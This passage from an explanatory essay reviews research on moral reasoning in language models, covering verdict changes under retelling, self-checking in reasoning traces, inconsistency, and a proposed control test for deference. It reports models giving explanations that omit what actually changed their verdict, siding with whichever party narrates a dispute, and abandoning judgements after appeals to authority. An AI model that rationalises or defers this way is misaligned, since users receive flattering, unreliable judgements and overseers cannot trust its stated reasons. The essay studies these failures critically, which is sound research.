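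The measure exaggerates these changes, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that a model uses whatever argument is available. The leading theory often received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small shift in emphasis could put another theory ahead. The prompt may also have caused some of the changes, since all three models moved towards utilitarianism at the step that asked for several perspectives. The scoring model rated most of the switches unjustified, but people who read a sample of them judged 94 per cent logical. People also rated traces with switches as no less coherent than traces without them. Most human moral arguments mix consequences, duties and character, and people don't usually take this as a sign of confusion.

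For two of the models, Huang and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to predict the mix of theories at each step from the model's internal activity. Its error was 17 to 22 per cent lower than that of a baseline that used only the step's position, so the labels correspond to something inside the model. But the researchers recorded the activity just as the model finished writing the step, when we would expect it to contain information about what the model had written. The probe's success therefore does not show that a utilitarian step led to the verdict.

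An experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing whether a model's reasons affect its verdicts. Six OpenAI models wrote structured steps about 100 scenarios and chose answers, which the researchers compared with standard ones. The models' answers matched the standard ones 60.8 per cent of the time when they could draw on any theory, and 53.4 per cent when they had to use a single theory. Restricting the kinds of reasons changed the verdicts, so the reasons may have influenced them. But the instruction to think like a Kantian could also have affected the verdict directly, whatever the model wrote in its steps.

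### Verdicts that change with the telling

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used the Reddit disputes to look for unreported influences in another way. The study rewrote each dispute several times, each time trying to keep the moral conflict the same, and counted how often the verdict changed. The last row of the table comes from the smaller sample of 100 disputes.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
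|---|---|
| Nothing (the model judged the same text again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| A short cue, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The point of view or the forum's style of narration | 24.3% |
| The instruction to choose a verdict, which the researchers removed | 55.0% |

Trivial details made no more difference to the verdicts than repeating the question did, but retelling the story made a large difference. Across all the rewritten versions, more than half of the changed verdicts moved the narrator from blameless to blameworthy or the reverse. The 55 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks, because without the instruction about a fifth of the replies gave no verdict, and two people who sorted a sample of such replies into verdicts agreed on only two-thirds of them.

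In one dispute, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, because caffeine had given her severe anxiety before. He ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed him. One response called him paternalistic, and another said he should have respected her autonomy.

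He was just as paternalistic in the first version. His final sentence changed the verdict, but the reasons quoted for the new verdict concern only how he treated his girlfriend. The researchers conclude that such explanations are rationalisations fitted to the verdict. That is too strong as a general conclusion, because paternalism may have counted against him in both versions, with his confidence adding enough to change the verdict. The explanation would then be incomplete but not false, like that of a juror who was influenced by both the fingerprints and the defendant's appearance but mentions only the fingerprints.

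The new sentence may also have been morally relevant. A man who asks whether he was wrong shows some willingness to reconsider, and a human reader might judge him more kindly for it. The researchers concede something similar about retelling a story from another point of view, which can change how responsible or distant someone seems.

They also examined 9,831 reasoning traces from three models for signs of checking, which meant comparing the conclusion with the facts, reconsidering a first leaning or weighing another interpretation. They found some checking in 45.8 per cent of the traces. Fewer would qualify under Paxton and Greene's definition, because it requires comparing the verdict with another moral commitment, and a model can reread the facts of a dispute without doing that.

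Models gave less stable verdicts when they checked their conclusions. When a model checked under all three formats of the prompt, its verdicts agreed in only 37.9 per cent of cases, compared with 76.2 per cent when it never checked. This doesn't show that checking made the verdicts worse, because the models tended to check on the same disputes, which were probably the hard ones, where a careful person would also hesitate. But one model, QwQ-32B, checked in 63 per cent of its traces and was still the least stable of the reasoning models. The researchers describe it as writing "but wait" and cycling through the alternatives without settling on a consistent view.

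### Consistency and revision

Consistent verdicts are not enough to show that a model has tested its judgements against one another, which Paxton and Greene's definition of moral reasoning requires. A program that labelled every act wrong would be consistent without ever comparing two cases.

Many models give inconsistent moral judgments to begin with. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three small models to judge scenarios from the standpoint of a single ethical theory, using three differently framed questions about each scenario. They translated the answers into formal logic about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and checked for contradictions. The share of answer pairs that contradicted each other ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the theory and the scenario. Some of the differences may have been reasonable, because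 the questions about a scenario raised slightly different moral tensions. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones.

Training can make a model's moral verdicts steadier without stopping it from siding with whoever describes the conflict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model trained with rewards for its moral arguments. Before the training, swapping the order of the options changed the model's verdict on 14.3 per cent of ambiguous dilemmas, and afterwards on 6.6 per cent. But when each of the two people in a conflict described it, the model sided with the one telling the story about as often as before (45.3 per cent of the time before training and 44.0 per cent after). A model that tells a woman her sister wronged her, and tells the sister the opposite, contradicts itself about the same event. After training, the model was also more likely to accept the user's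 framing of a problem.

A model gives these contradictory answers in separate conversations, so it can't see one when it writes the other. A person who had forgotten her first answer could also contradict herself. A fairer test of reasoning would show the model both verdicts and ask how it would respond to the contradiction.

The model could meet Paxton and Greene's definition without revising either verdict. But if it never revised a verdict, we would have little reason to think that its comparisons affected its judgements. Revision is useful evidence that they do, provided that the model is responding to the conflict and not just giving in to the user.

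Models readily change their moral judgements when challenged. Huang and colleagues took 40 moral arguments that two models had written and tried to talk the models out of their conclusions. The models reported a changed judgement in 39 of the 40 cases after an appeal to authority, in 31 after an emotional appeal, and in 24 after an argument that redescribed the consequences. The sample is small, and the counts include judgements that the models only modified. Still, the appeals to authority worked best, and citing an authority does not identify any inconsistency in what the model has written. If a user tells such a model that its verdicts conflict and it changes one, it may just be deferring to the user.

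Control cases would distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose researchers collect 100 pairs of verdicts that really conflict, such as approving of one employee who reads a colleague's private letters out of curiosity and condemning another who does the same. They also collect 100 pairs that only appear to conflict, such as allowing a mother to read her son's messages but not allowing a husband to read his wife's diary. For every pair, they tell the model in the same words that its two verdicts are inconsistent.

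| Model | Revises when the verdicts conflict | Revises when they do not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 5 |
| B | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 60 |

The two models revise equally often when there is a real conflict. But Model A revises almost as often when the user is wrong, so most of its revisions are probably deference. Model B usually keeps its verdicts when the cases differ in a relevant way, which suggests that it has compared them. The researchers could also vary which of the two verdicts the user criticises. Always dropping the criticised verdict may be deference, but a model that sometimes keeps it and drops the other is more plausibly weighing the two.

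None of the studies described here makes this comparison. Nokhiz and colleagues looked for contradictions without asking the models to resolve them, and Huang and colleagues pressed the models to change their minds without showing them a contradiction.
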